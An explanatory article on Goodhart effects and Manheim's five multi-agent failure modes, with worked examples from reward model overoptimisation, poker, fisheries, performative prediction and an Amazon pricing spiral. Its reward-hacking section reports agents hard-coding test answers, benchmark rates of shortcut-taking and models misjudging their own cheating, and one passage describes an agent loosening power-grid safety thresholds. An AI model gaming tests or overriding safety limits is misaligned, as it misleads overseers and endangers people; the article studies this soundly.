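# Multi-agent failure modes in AI systems, compared with single-agent overoptimisation

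## Single-agent overoptimisation and what counts as a multi-agent failure

Multi-agent failure modes are ways an AI system that can work well ends up doing badly because of what other agents, human or artificial, do in the same environment. They can arise wherever automated systems interact, such as in a market where programs set competing prices or in a team of AI agents sharing one task. David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sorts them into five kinds. The list builds on single-agent overoptimisation, an older and better-studied problem in which a system, even with no other agents around, goes too far in pursuing a measurable stand-in for what its owner wants.

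### Goal and metric

A visitor to an unfamiliar city wants a good dinner. She cannot try all two thousand restaurants first, so she sorts a review site by star rating and picks the top one. She is the agent, a term for anything that chooses actions to get some result. The good dinner is her goal (G), and the star rating is her metric (M), the proxy she optimises in place of the goal. Optimising here just means searching the options for a higher rating. This works for most of the list, since a restaurant with 4.5 stars is usually better than one with 2.5. It works less well at the very top, where a perfect 5.0 is often based on only a few reviews.

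For an AI system, the goal is what its developer or user wants from it, and the metric is the number it is trained or instructed to raise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalises this by giving each possible state s of a system a goal value G(s) and a metric value M(s). The agent does not know enough to act on G, so it picks a threshold c and accepts only states with M(s) ≥ c. The higher it sets c, the harder it optimises. Overoptimisation, or a Goodhart effect, occurs when that pressure destroys the statistical relationship between M and G that made M worth using.

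Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that regularities in monetary data tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways to fail alone

The slogan covers several different mechanisms, and Manheim's paper starts from four of them.

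In the regressional failure the metric is the goal plus noise:

M = G + noise

Whoever selects for a high M selects for a high G and for lucky noise at the same time. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero, the goal value to expect from a score of m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the expected goal value is 1.5 for a score of 3 and 3 for a score of 6. The shortfall grows from 1.5 points to 3, but the goal value still rises with the score. An agent that faces only this failure should therefore keep choosing the highest score, but expect the goal value to be lower than that score. This failure is the mildest of the four, but nobody can eliminate it because every inexact metric has some noise.

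An extremal failure through an insufficient model needs no noise at all. Here the agent has learned a simplified relationship that holds well enough in the states it has seen, and optimisation carries it out of them. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where G′ can stand for the part that the simplification gets wrong. Suppose a gardener has tried up to five scoops of fertiliser and found that each adds about a kilo of tomatoes. Her metric is M = x, one kilo per scoop. The true gain is G = x − x²/100. At five scoops the error is a quarter of a kilo, which she would hardly notice. At fifty the metric promises 50 kilos and the garden gives 25, the most it will ever give, and at a hundred the gain is zero. The term x²/100 was at work from the first scoop, only too small to see.

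An extremal failure through a change of regime looks similar from the outside, but the relationship itself breaks at some point a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

Let a be 10, x be 0 and y be −15. A state that scores 10 is then worth 10, but a state that scores 11 is worth −4. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so the relationship between measured wind and damage changes at that speed. The gardener could in principle have found her curve by measuring the first five scoops more carefully, but no amount of data from below a would reveal y.

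So far the agent has only chosen among states. The causal failure appears when it intervenes in the world and thereby changes what the metric depends on. Say that the scores on two school tests share a cause X, a general skill at taking tests:

M = X + error₁, G = X + error₂

If X and the two errors are independent and have the same variance, the scores correlate at 0.5. Suppose a teacher then drills every pupil to the same high level of test-taking skill, X. Only the errors now vary, so the correlation drops to zero. Both scores may well have gone up, but one no longer predicts the other. A cruder method is to change the marks in the register, which raises M without changing learning.

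Manheim and Garrabrant stress that a causal failure does not require a false belief. A builder who understands wind perfectly may still put up so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind that made it attractive. Manheim's later paper describes the failure more narrowly, as acting on a model that gets the causes wrong. This suits his purpose because, when there are several agents, the usual problem is a model that omits one of them.

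### Overoptimisation in trained models

Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is a metric in the full sense, and the difficulty in studying it is that human judgement costs too much to track the goal alongside. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by letting a large reward model of 6 billion parameters play the human. Its scores served as the goal, which they called the gold reward. Smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts and served as the metric. As optimisation pushed the metric up, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. When the method was to generate n answers and keep the one that the metric ranked highest, the gold reward followed

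R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The peak lies at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also relates the curve to the Goodhart taxonomy. The metric climbs faster than the gold reward from the start, which the paper interprets as regressional. Well-behaved noise alone cannot explain the later fall in gold reward, because the goal never declines under the regressional formula. The paper attributes most of that fall to the extremal kind, in which the optimised answers leave the region that the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller β, the coefficient that governs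 the decline. A larger policy model (the model being optimised) did not overoptimise more than a small one, though the paper compared only two sizes.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence the developer allows or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 40%. For their smallest proxy, this curve fitted with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line. A plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

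Optimising a proxy does not always improve the true goal, even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained in legal reasoning with a proxy reward based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

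### Reward hacking in current agents

Outside such controlled training runs, researchers mostly count cases of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way the task's designer did not intend. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, sometimes while citing the instruction not to.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut when it is optional. They gave seven frontier agents (agents built on the most capable models of the time) small data-modelling tasks and told them to raise a public test score. In one task, many rows of data belong to the same user or device, and the same users appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can learn the real pattern, or it can look up each user's average and copy it, which does very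 well on the public test but fails on a hidden test with new users.

Two AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often never engaged with the task, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the two tasks that asked for a numerical prediction, the median error of a hacked run was about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one; for the other runs, the difference was about 0.01. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the prompt lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in the large majority of the hacked runs that Prasad and colleagues checked, so ignorance explains little of the hacking.

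Hacking rates depend on the task as well as the model, so these percentages do not carry over from one test to another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, reports rates between 0% and 13.9%. One of the two models at 0% is Claude Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor of the model with the highest rate in BAITBENCH. The model may have changed between versions, but the available shortcuts also differ, and exploiting one in the data can pass for clever modelling in a way that tampering with a test cannot.

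Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same agent set-up. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. For this model the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how one treats the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Asking models afterwards does not help much, because when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so, they described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks a model's cheating depends substantially on how developers train it, not just on its raw capability.

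### When further optimisation turns harmful

The measurements above include both wasted effort and damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the difference depends on the tail of the error M − G, that is, on how often the error is enormous. If the error is normally distributed, an extreme score still reflects a good deal of real quality. If it follows a power law, huge errors are more common, and an extreme score is most likely the result of one. They call the effect weak when pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. By this standard, the effect was weak in the legal-reasoning run and strong in the decline after Gao's peak.

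According to one rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, even when a metric and the goal correlate at 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of at least 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign class, in which the correlation between the metric and the goal fades among the top scorers but the goal keeps growing. The worked example with the score of 3 belongs to this class. The paper also drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one case, where large errors occur mainly when the goal is low, raising the metric drives the expected goal to zero, its lowest possible value. Oddly, the expected goal falls faster when the tail is lighter.

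In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a very capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They prove that the agent does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. In their example, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

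The main theorem is limited by its assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, whereas people train reward models precisely because values generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and leave more ordinary kinds of generalisation to later work. They also prove that an agent with a poor objective can still improve on the starting point if its capability is held to the right level, which is consistent with Gao's curves rising before they fall.

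### What makes a failure multi-agent

Overoptimisation can happen when a single agent pursues a metric, with no other agents involved. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as a case in which the actions of one or more other agents cause an agent that can achieve good outcomes in some scenarios to behave in a way that harms its own outcome. Suppose the owner of a bad restaurant writes forty glowing reviews of it. A visitor sorts restaurants by rating, goes there and eats badly. Her method had served her well in other cities, but the owner's reviews caused it to lead her to a bad restaurant.

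Under this definition, an agent fails only if it is harmed itself. Two pricing programs that drift into charging high prices and both profit have not failed, no matter how much their customers lose. Malice is possible but not necessary. If a hundred other visitors to the review site sort the same list on the same evening and pick the same restaurant, the kitchen is overrun and everyone has a poor dinner. The system as a whole doesn't have to fail either. The review site keeps its traffic, and a market can work well while one trader loses money to another's trick. The definition makes no assumption about how the agent learns or optimises, but it does require contact with other agents, so an AI that its developers had truly sealed off from the world could not fail this way.

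Manheim relates the definition to the single-agent failures. Either the agent's objective stops matching its goal, as in the regressional and extremal cases, or the learned relationship between actions, metric and goal changes, as in the causal case. Multi-agent failures differ only in how the agent reaches that point. An agent acting alone has to optimise hard to reach the region where its metric breaks down, but other agents can contribute some of that optimisation or shift the region to include the agent's current position.

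### The origin of the five modes

The taxonomy began on internet forums. In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, the last of which involves agents exploiting someone else's metric. He and Manheim gave formulas for these effects in their 2018 paper and noted that the adversarial case needed more work. Manheim returned to that case later that year in a forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, which included a list headed "5 Ways Multiple Agents Ruin Everything". He asked for feedback and said he did not know whether the list was exhaustive or whether its items overlapped. He released a preprint in October 2018 and published the journal article on 5 April 2019, by which time he called the list conceptually complete.

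The article classifies some failures differently from the post. It moves the adversarial failure out of the single-agent group but still lists four failures there, because it counts the two extremal failures separately. It also puts exploiting quirks in a victim's goal function under adversarial misalignment, whereas the post put it under goal co-option.

Accidental steering happens when several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not foresee, triggering an overoptimisation failure. A coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. In adversarial misalignment, an opponent uses its knowledge of a victim's metric to make the victim's own optimisation serve the opponent. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding another agent false evidence, or hiding true evidence so that it sees a biased sample. In goal co-option, or direct hacking,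 an opponent gets into the systems that the victim runs on or relies on and changes the victim's goal, data or output.

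## Why other agents are harder to model than the rest of the world

Manheim argues that multi-agent failures are in some sense unavoidable. Every agent works with a simplified model of the world, and the gaps in that model matter more once other agents act in the same world. His paper uses poker to introduce the argument.

### Cards and bets

In Texas Hold'em each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. If nobody bet, the game would be a matter of counting. The number of ways to deal to P players is

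52! / ((47 − 2P)! × 2^P × 5!)

The count is divided by 2^P because the order of the two cards in each player's hand makes no difference. Manheim's paper uses 2P instead. Both give about 2.8 × 10¹² deals for two players, but 2P gives too many for larger tables. The correct total for three players is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, compared with the paper's 3.3 × 10¹⁵, and for four players it is 2.1 × 10¹⁸, compared with 4.1 × 10¹⁸. The error does not affect his conclusion that the betting is harder to handle than the cards.

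Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the states of the two-player game, including betting. There are 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states when the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of bets. Betting multiplies the count by about 5,700, and the order in which the shared cards appear multiplies it by another 20. When players may bet almost any whole number of dollars from a stack of $20,000, there are 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states with the same deck.

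Size is only part of the difficulty. A bet also carries information about the bettor's cards, and the bettor knows it. Suppose Ann holds a middling hand, the pot is $100, and Ben bets another $100. Half the hands he might hold beat hers, and he always bets with those. If she calls, she risks $100 to win $200, so calling is profitable only if more than a third of his bets are bluffs. If Ben bluffs with one losing hand in three, a quarter of his bets are bluffs and Ann should fold. But if she always folds, he should bluff with every losing hand. Half of his bets are then bluffs, so she should call. If she always calls, he should stop bluffing, and then she should fold again.

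The cards are the same throughout, but Ann's best move depends on how often Ben bluffs, which depends on how often he expects her to fold. The cycle stops only when Ben bluffs with half his losing hands and Ann calls half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

When Manheim's article appeared, poker programs had beaten the best humans only at two-player tables. Three months later, Brown and Sandholm (2019) presented Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Hold'em. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against professionals, playing five at a time from a group of 13. Pluribus did this with a very rough model of the other players. It considers between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision, and when it looks ahead it assumes that each player will choose among four ways of playing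 out the hand. It does not adapt to anyone's habits. Winning at poker evidently does not require a complete model of the opponents, though poker is a favourable case because the rules are fixed and the players all openly want the same thing.

### From simplified models to failures

Even a moderately complex system has far more states than any model can represent, so every learner, human or machine, builds an approximation from the data it has seen. Optimisation then moves the system away from those data, which is how a single agent runs into the extremal failures. Other agents are part of the system too, so the learner's model of them is also an approximation, and often a crude one. Many models treat other agents' behaviour as noise, or assume that nobody is hostile. Manheim concludes that such models will be vulnerable to overoptimisation.

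In support he cites a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, which Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved for a regulator that tries to keep outcomes as constant as possible. Manheim takes its contrapositive to be that nobody can control a system perfectly with a model simpler than the system itself. This does not follow. Conant and Ashby show that the simplest of the best regulators acts according to a mapping

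h: S → R

from states of the system to responses of the regulator. The mapping can send a great many states to one response. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it lumps together countless different states of the house, and the house stays warm. A model can be far simpler than its system and still be good enough.

The good regulator theorem is also weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only some good regulators, since an unnecessarily complicated one can do equally well without being a model. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though those beliefs may be trivial. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original claim "simply false" if making a model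 means reconstructing the system's variables.

Ashby's law of requisite variety would have supported Manheim's argument better. If ten disturbances each need a different response and the regulator has only four responses, it will handle some of them badly. Simplification does harm when it merges situations that need different actions. An opponent may well look for situations that the regulator fails to distinguish, whereas nothing in a house does this to a thermostat. Conant and Ashby also assume that the frequencies of the system's states stay constant, or at most change slowly. Ben's bluffing rate violates that assumption because it depends on what Ann does. So Manheim's conclusion is better supported for agents that respond to each other than for complex systems in general, which is more or less the reverse of how he derives it.

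### Models that contain each other

Manheim also relies on *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which describes the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store a full description of it. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the learner's initial hypotheses include the true description. Without that assumption, the learner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and it may get the causes wrong.

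The assumption is often unrealistic for a physical environment, but it can be self-contradictory when the environment includes other agents. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. Similarly, two programs that each simulate the other before making a move will never move.

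Game theorists know a version of this as the grain of truth problem. Each player must give some probability to what the others will actually do, while the others are choosing their strategies in the same way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reviews two well-known negative results. John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games no set of strategies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once, including that the players learn to predict each other and that each always has a nearly best reply within the set. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random changes to the payoffs can prevent players from ever learning to predict each other. In a game like Ann and Ben's, a rational player randomises between two moves only if their expected payoffs are exactly equal, and a random change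 almost always makes them unequal.

Wyeth and colleagues then construct a set of strategies to which neither result applies. It contains every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as the best replies to beliefs about that set, and Bayesian players who use it in a repeated game eventually come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of construction to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Consistent mutual prediction is therefore possible in principle, but far from deployable, because a computer can only approximate Wyeth and colleagues' strategies ever more closely and cannot determine at any point how close it has come.

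Other agents can be easier to predict than the rest of the world if they resemble the agent predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues note that AI systems built on the same base model tend to behave alike in similar situations, so each can use what it knows about itself to predict the others. Two identical copies might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each copy would take its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too.

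### How often, and how badly

The argument shows that an agent's model of other agents has gaps, but not that anyone's optimisation will reach a gap, that the gap will change which action is best, or that the loss will be large. Drivers, for example, have very rough models of one another, yet most journeys end without a crash.

Manheim wrote in 2019 that the failures seen so far were "minimally disruptive". He attributed this to the rudimentary agents then in use, and predicted that the problems would grow as systems became more complex and more numerous. This forecast may well be right, but it does not follow from the impossibility of a perfect model. He also suggests that agents with more accurate models of their opponents will manipulate simpler agents. If so, the difference in accuracy between two agents matters more than the accuracy of either, and progress that improves both would not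 necessarily widen that difference.

### The dispute over game theory

In a forum post about his paper, Manheim objected that game theory, the obvious tool for studying agents that reason about each other, relies on assumptions that remove the difficult part of the problem. Its standard models assume that players are rational Bayesians who know each other's objectives. Real agents are too limited to be perfect Bayesians, and they often do not know what the others want. A theorist can replace known objectives with a probability distribution over possible ones, but then has to explain where the distribution comes from and what happens if the real objective is not in it.

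Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that these assumptions are not so bad in simple settings, and that overfishing would occur even if everyone knew exactly what it would lead to. Suppose ten boats share a fishery. An extra tonne earns the boat that lands it $100, but costs the fleet $300 in later catches, spread evenly over all ten. The boat gains $70 overall, but if all ten boats land an extra tonne, each loses $200. Knowing this in advance doesn't remove a skipper's incentive to land the extra tonne.

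Shah's example weakens Manheim's argument more than Shah seems to have intended. Manheim's paper attributes all five failure modes to models that do not fully account for what other agents do. The skippers' models account for this completely, but their incentives still lead them to lose money. An enforced quota would help them, but better prediction would not. Manheim agreed that several older fields had studied such problems, but added that game theorists had told him their solutions can fail when the problem changes slightly.

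Another difficulty remains even when both of the disputed assumptions hold. Brown and Sandholm illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which all players pick a point on a ring at the same time and want to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any equal spacing is a Nash equilibrium. On a clock face, the equilibria include 12, 4 and 8; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11. If one player works out the first and goes to 12, another works out the second and goes to 6, and the last works out the third and goes to 11, two of them end up only an hour apart, even though each followed a correct solution. Shah is right that game theory can explain why a bad outcome persists among well-informed agents, but an agent often cannot use it to predict what the others are about to do.

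### What changes for the agent that fails

A lone agent overoptimises by pushing its metric too far, so in principle it can avoid the harm by pushing less. When other agents are present, an agent can fail without doing anything unusual. The restaurant visitor misled by forty fake reviews had sorted the list as she always did. Optimising less might have limited the damage, but the fake reviews would still have been there.

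For the same reason, a developer who tests an agent by itself may find nothing wrong with it. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir argues that testers have to search over combinations of world states and the behaviour of other agents. If a tester would try 1,000 situations for a single agent, and each other agent might behave in 50 ways, adding one agent gives 50,000 combinations and adding three gives 125 million. The agent may also meet others more capable than any the tester can produce. A simulated opponent rewarded for making the agent fail may be more hostile than any real agent, in which case the tester finds failures that are unlikely to happen in practice.

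A fix for a failure is also less likely to last when other agents can adapt to it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning improves an agent's behaviour on past data and assumes that the environment stays the same, even though the other agents in it are also learning. A gardener who has measured how her tomatoes respond to fertiliser can use the same measurements next year, but if the restaurant visitor decides to ignore any place with fewer than fifty reviews, the owner can write more reviews to reach fifty.

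### A single-agent failure with another cause

Manheim later said in a forum comment that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This is often true from the victim's side. If the rating a visitor relies on has stopped tracking the quality of a restaurant's dinners, she can discover that by eating there, without knowing who wrote the reviews. Checking the goal directly from time to time is useful whether or not another agent is involved.

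One can write the inflated rating as M = G + noise, like any other inexact metric, but it needs a different remedy. Collecting more reviews improves the average when reviewers merely differ in taste, but a hundred reviews are no better than ten if the owner wrote ninety of them. The formula for the expected goal value also assumed that the noise is independent of the goal, which is doubtful here because the owner of a bad restaurant has the most reason to write fake reviews.

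Overfishing fits the remark less well. Each skipper's extra tonne brings in $70, so each boat's metric still matches its goal. The result could be called a single-agent failure if the whole fleet is treated as the agent, but that doesn't explain why ten skippers who all understand the problem fail to act as one.

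## Accidental steering: harmless actions that add up to harm

In accidental steering, at least one agent does not foresee how everyone's changes to the shared system will add up. The ten skippers, by contrast, knew what landing their extra tonnes would do to the fishery. Manheim also uses a fishing example, but his groups fish in different regions, and the collapse is accidental because each group sees only its local stock and none can see the total. Once the combined catch passes some level, the whole population collapses, and it recovers very slowly. Manheim calls this a type of coordination failure in passing, so the two modes are not sharply separated.

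### Two toy models

Manheim's model of group overoptimisation has several agents pushing one system in related ways. The link between metric and goal reverses at a limit a:

G = M where M ≤ a, and G = a − M where M > a

Each agent can add only a limited amount to the metric. Each amount is less than a, but together they exceed it. For example, if a is 10 and three agents can add 4 each, one agent working alone brings both the metric and the goal to 4, and two bring both to 8. When all three work, the metric rises to 12 but the goal falls to −2. A developer who tested these agents at full strength, alone or in pairs, would have found that the metric matched the goal exactly.

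In his model of threshold failure, each agent raises a variable of its own, xᵢ, which is also its metric. All the agents share a goal that depends on the total:

G = a + Σxᵢ where Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ where Σxᵢ > T

Here a is a constant and T is the threshold. With five agents, a threshold of 10, and each x starting at 1.9, the total is 9.5 and the goal is a + 9.5. If every agent raises its x to 2.1, each metric improves by 0.2, but the total rises to 10.5 and the goal falls by 20, to a − 10.5.

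Having the agents move one at a time shows why none of them gets a warning. The goal is a + 9.7 after the first agent moves and a + 9.9 after the second. The third agent takes the same step, and the goal falls to a − 10.1. An agent that watched the goal instead of its metric would have seen two improvements in a row just before the collapse, so checking the goal directly would reveal the damage only after it had happened.

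It would not reveal the cause either. With the total at 10.5, an agent that takes back its last step improves the goal by just 0.2, so the step seems to have hardly mattered. To bring the total back under the threshold, three agents have to step back, or one has to retreat by 0.5, more than twice as far as it advanced.

The agents would be safe if each kept its x at or below T/n, where n is the number of agents. That limit is 2 with five agents and about 1.67 with six, so an agent that has been safe at 1.9 for years can become part of a failure when a sixth joins. Manheim notes that even agents trying to collaborate have no obvious way to stay under the threshold if they cannot see each other's variables. Often nobody knows where the threshold is until the system has crossed it.

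### Why new agents pick untouched variables

Manheim adds that a factor nobody else is manipulating is likely to be easier to move and more rewarding. The gardener example shows why this is plausible. Her first scoop of fertiliser added about a kilo of tomatoes, but after 40 scoops the next one adds only about 0.2 kilos. A second gardener on the same plot would do better to try something else, such as pruning, and anyone who joined later would look for another method again.

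Each newcomer therefore tends to choose the variable with the shortest history, whose side effects people know least about. The plot can end up in a combination of conditions that nobody has observed, even though the fertiliser, the water and the pruning would each be ordinary alone. Limiting how hard each agent may push its own variable does not prevent this.

Manheim's real-world example is academic research, where researchers competing for publications keep finding new ways to weaken statistical rigour. He also cites a model in which agents share a goal for society but compete on a metric, and evolve strategies that together defeat the goal. He does not measure how often new agents choose untouched variables, so this part of his account is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding.

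### Learners that change each other's data

The toy agents do not learn. Agents that do can also steer each other through the data they generate. Performative prediction, a framework from 2020, describes a single learner whose predictions change the outcomes it later trains on. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended it to several learners. Learner i chooses a model xᵢ to minimise its expected loss

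Lᵢ = E[ℓᵢ(xᵢ, zᵢ)], with zᵢ drawn from Dᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Each learner i sees data zᵢ drawn from a distribution Dᵢ that depends on all the learners' models. Narang and colleagues give the example of navigation apps. Each app forecasts travel times, drivers use the forecasts to choose routes, and their choices determine the travel times that all the apps then record. A set of models is performatively stable if each model is the best possible for the data they produce together, so that retraining would leave them all unchanged.

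Whether repeated retraining leads there depends on

ρ = √( Σ (βᵢγᵢ/α)² )

where γᵢ measures how far learner i's data shift when the models change, βᵢ how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of its loss, and α how sharply the losses curve around their minimum. If ρ is below 1, exactly one stable set of models exists, and each round of retraining shrinks the distance to it at least by the factor ρ. Every learner adds a term to the sum, so the condition becomes harder to meet as learners join.

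It can fail with only two navigation apps. Suppose they forecast the time on one road as x₁ and x₂ minutes. Higher forecasts keep drivers away, so the actual time is 44 − 0.6(x₁ + x₂) minutes. If both apps forecast 20, the road takes exactly 20 minutes, so those forecasts are stable. With a squared-error loss, ρ is 0.6 if only one app retrains and 1.2 if both do. Suppose each app that retrains starts one minute too high, at 21.

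| Round | One app retrains on the latest data, the other stays at 20 | Both retrain on the latest data | Both retrain on all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| 2 | 19.40 | 18.80 | 18.80 |
| 3 | 20.36 | 21.44 | 20.12 |
| 4 | 19.78 | 18.27 | 20.03 |
| 5 | 20.13 | 22.07 | 20.01 |

When only one app retrains, its forecast of the road's travel time settles. When both retrain on the latest data, each corrects the whole error without allowing for the other's correction, and the error grows by a fifth every round. If one app had started with a forecast of 21 minutes and the other with 19, their errors would have cancelled and the road would have taken 20 minutes. The harm comes from errors in the same direction, which soon become the norm because two apps that retrain on the same road's latest times make the same forecast from then on.

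The last column of the table shows that the problem lies partly in the method of retraining. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that if every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, a random mixture of the models deployed over time becomes stable, regardless of how many learners there are or how strongly they influence the data. With a no-regret algorithm, a learner's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data is such an algorithm when the loss is squared error, as it is here.

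It also holds where the condition on ρ cannot apply. For example, a school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction causes a jump in the outcome. Farina and Perdomo recall an extreme case in which a single learner forecasts an outcome that is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. If the learner retrains on the latest outcome, its forecasts will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

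The guarantee applies to the mixture, though, not to the individual model a company is running. A stable outcome can also be bad. Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable models have the highest possible loss. Learners can steer each other to an outcome that is bad for all of them but that none of them has a reason to leave.

How fast the learners adjust matters too. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners who all predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades move. Each learner has some influence on the outcome, which for a fund could be its capital. The learners improve their models in steps whose size depends on a learning rate. If that rate is small enough for their total influence, they converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, Piliouras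 and Yu prove that in some settings the learning becomes chaotic once the total influence is large enough. Tiny differences between starting points then grow exponentially, which makes it hopeless to predict where the models will be.

In their simulation the stable value is 0.7, but the model never settled there with η = 0.05 and L = 14. Their update rule implies that, at this learning rate, the stable point stops attracting nearby models when L passes about 8.5. Eight learners with an influence of 1 each would settle, but adding a ninth would keep all of them from settling. If every learner halved its learning rate, eighteen could settle. Lower learning rates help, but only up to some number of learners, and no learner controls that number.

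### Two programs and a book about flies

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon produced a runaway price increase without any learning. The biologist Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a member of his lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times the new profnath price. One full round therefore multiplied each price by

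0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

This is growth of 27% a day, so the prices doubled about every three days. Early on, Eisen noted a bordeebook price of $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds bring that to within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. The same two rules would take about 51 rounds to raise $134.97 back to the peak, so the programs may have run unwatched for about seven weeks.

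Either rule is harmless against a fixed price. If a competitor's price stays at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, with no further changes. When the two rules respond to each other, prices rise without limit if the product of the multipliers is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have caused the same upward spiral, though a smaller markup than the one it used would have made prices rise more slowly.

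Undercutting a rival by a few cents is a sensible way to win sales. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge well above profnath's price. Both programs met their targets exactly every day, at prices nobody would pay. The harm to the sellers was at most a lost sale or two.

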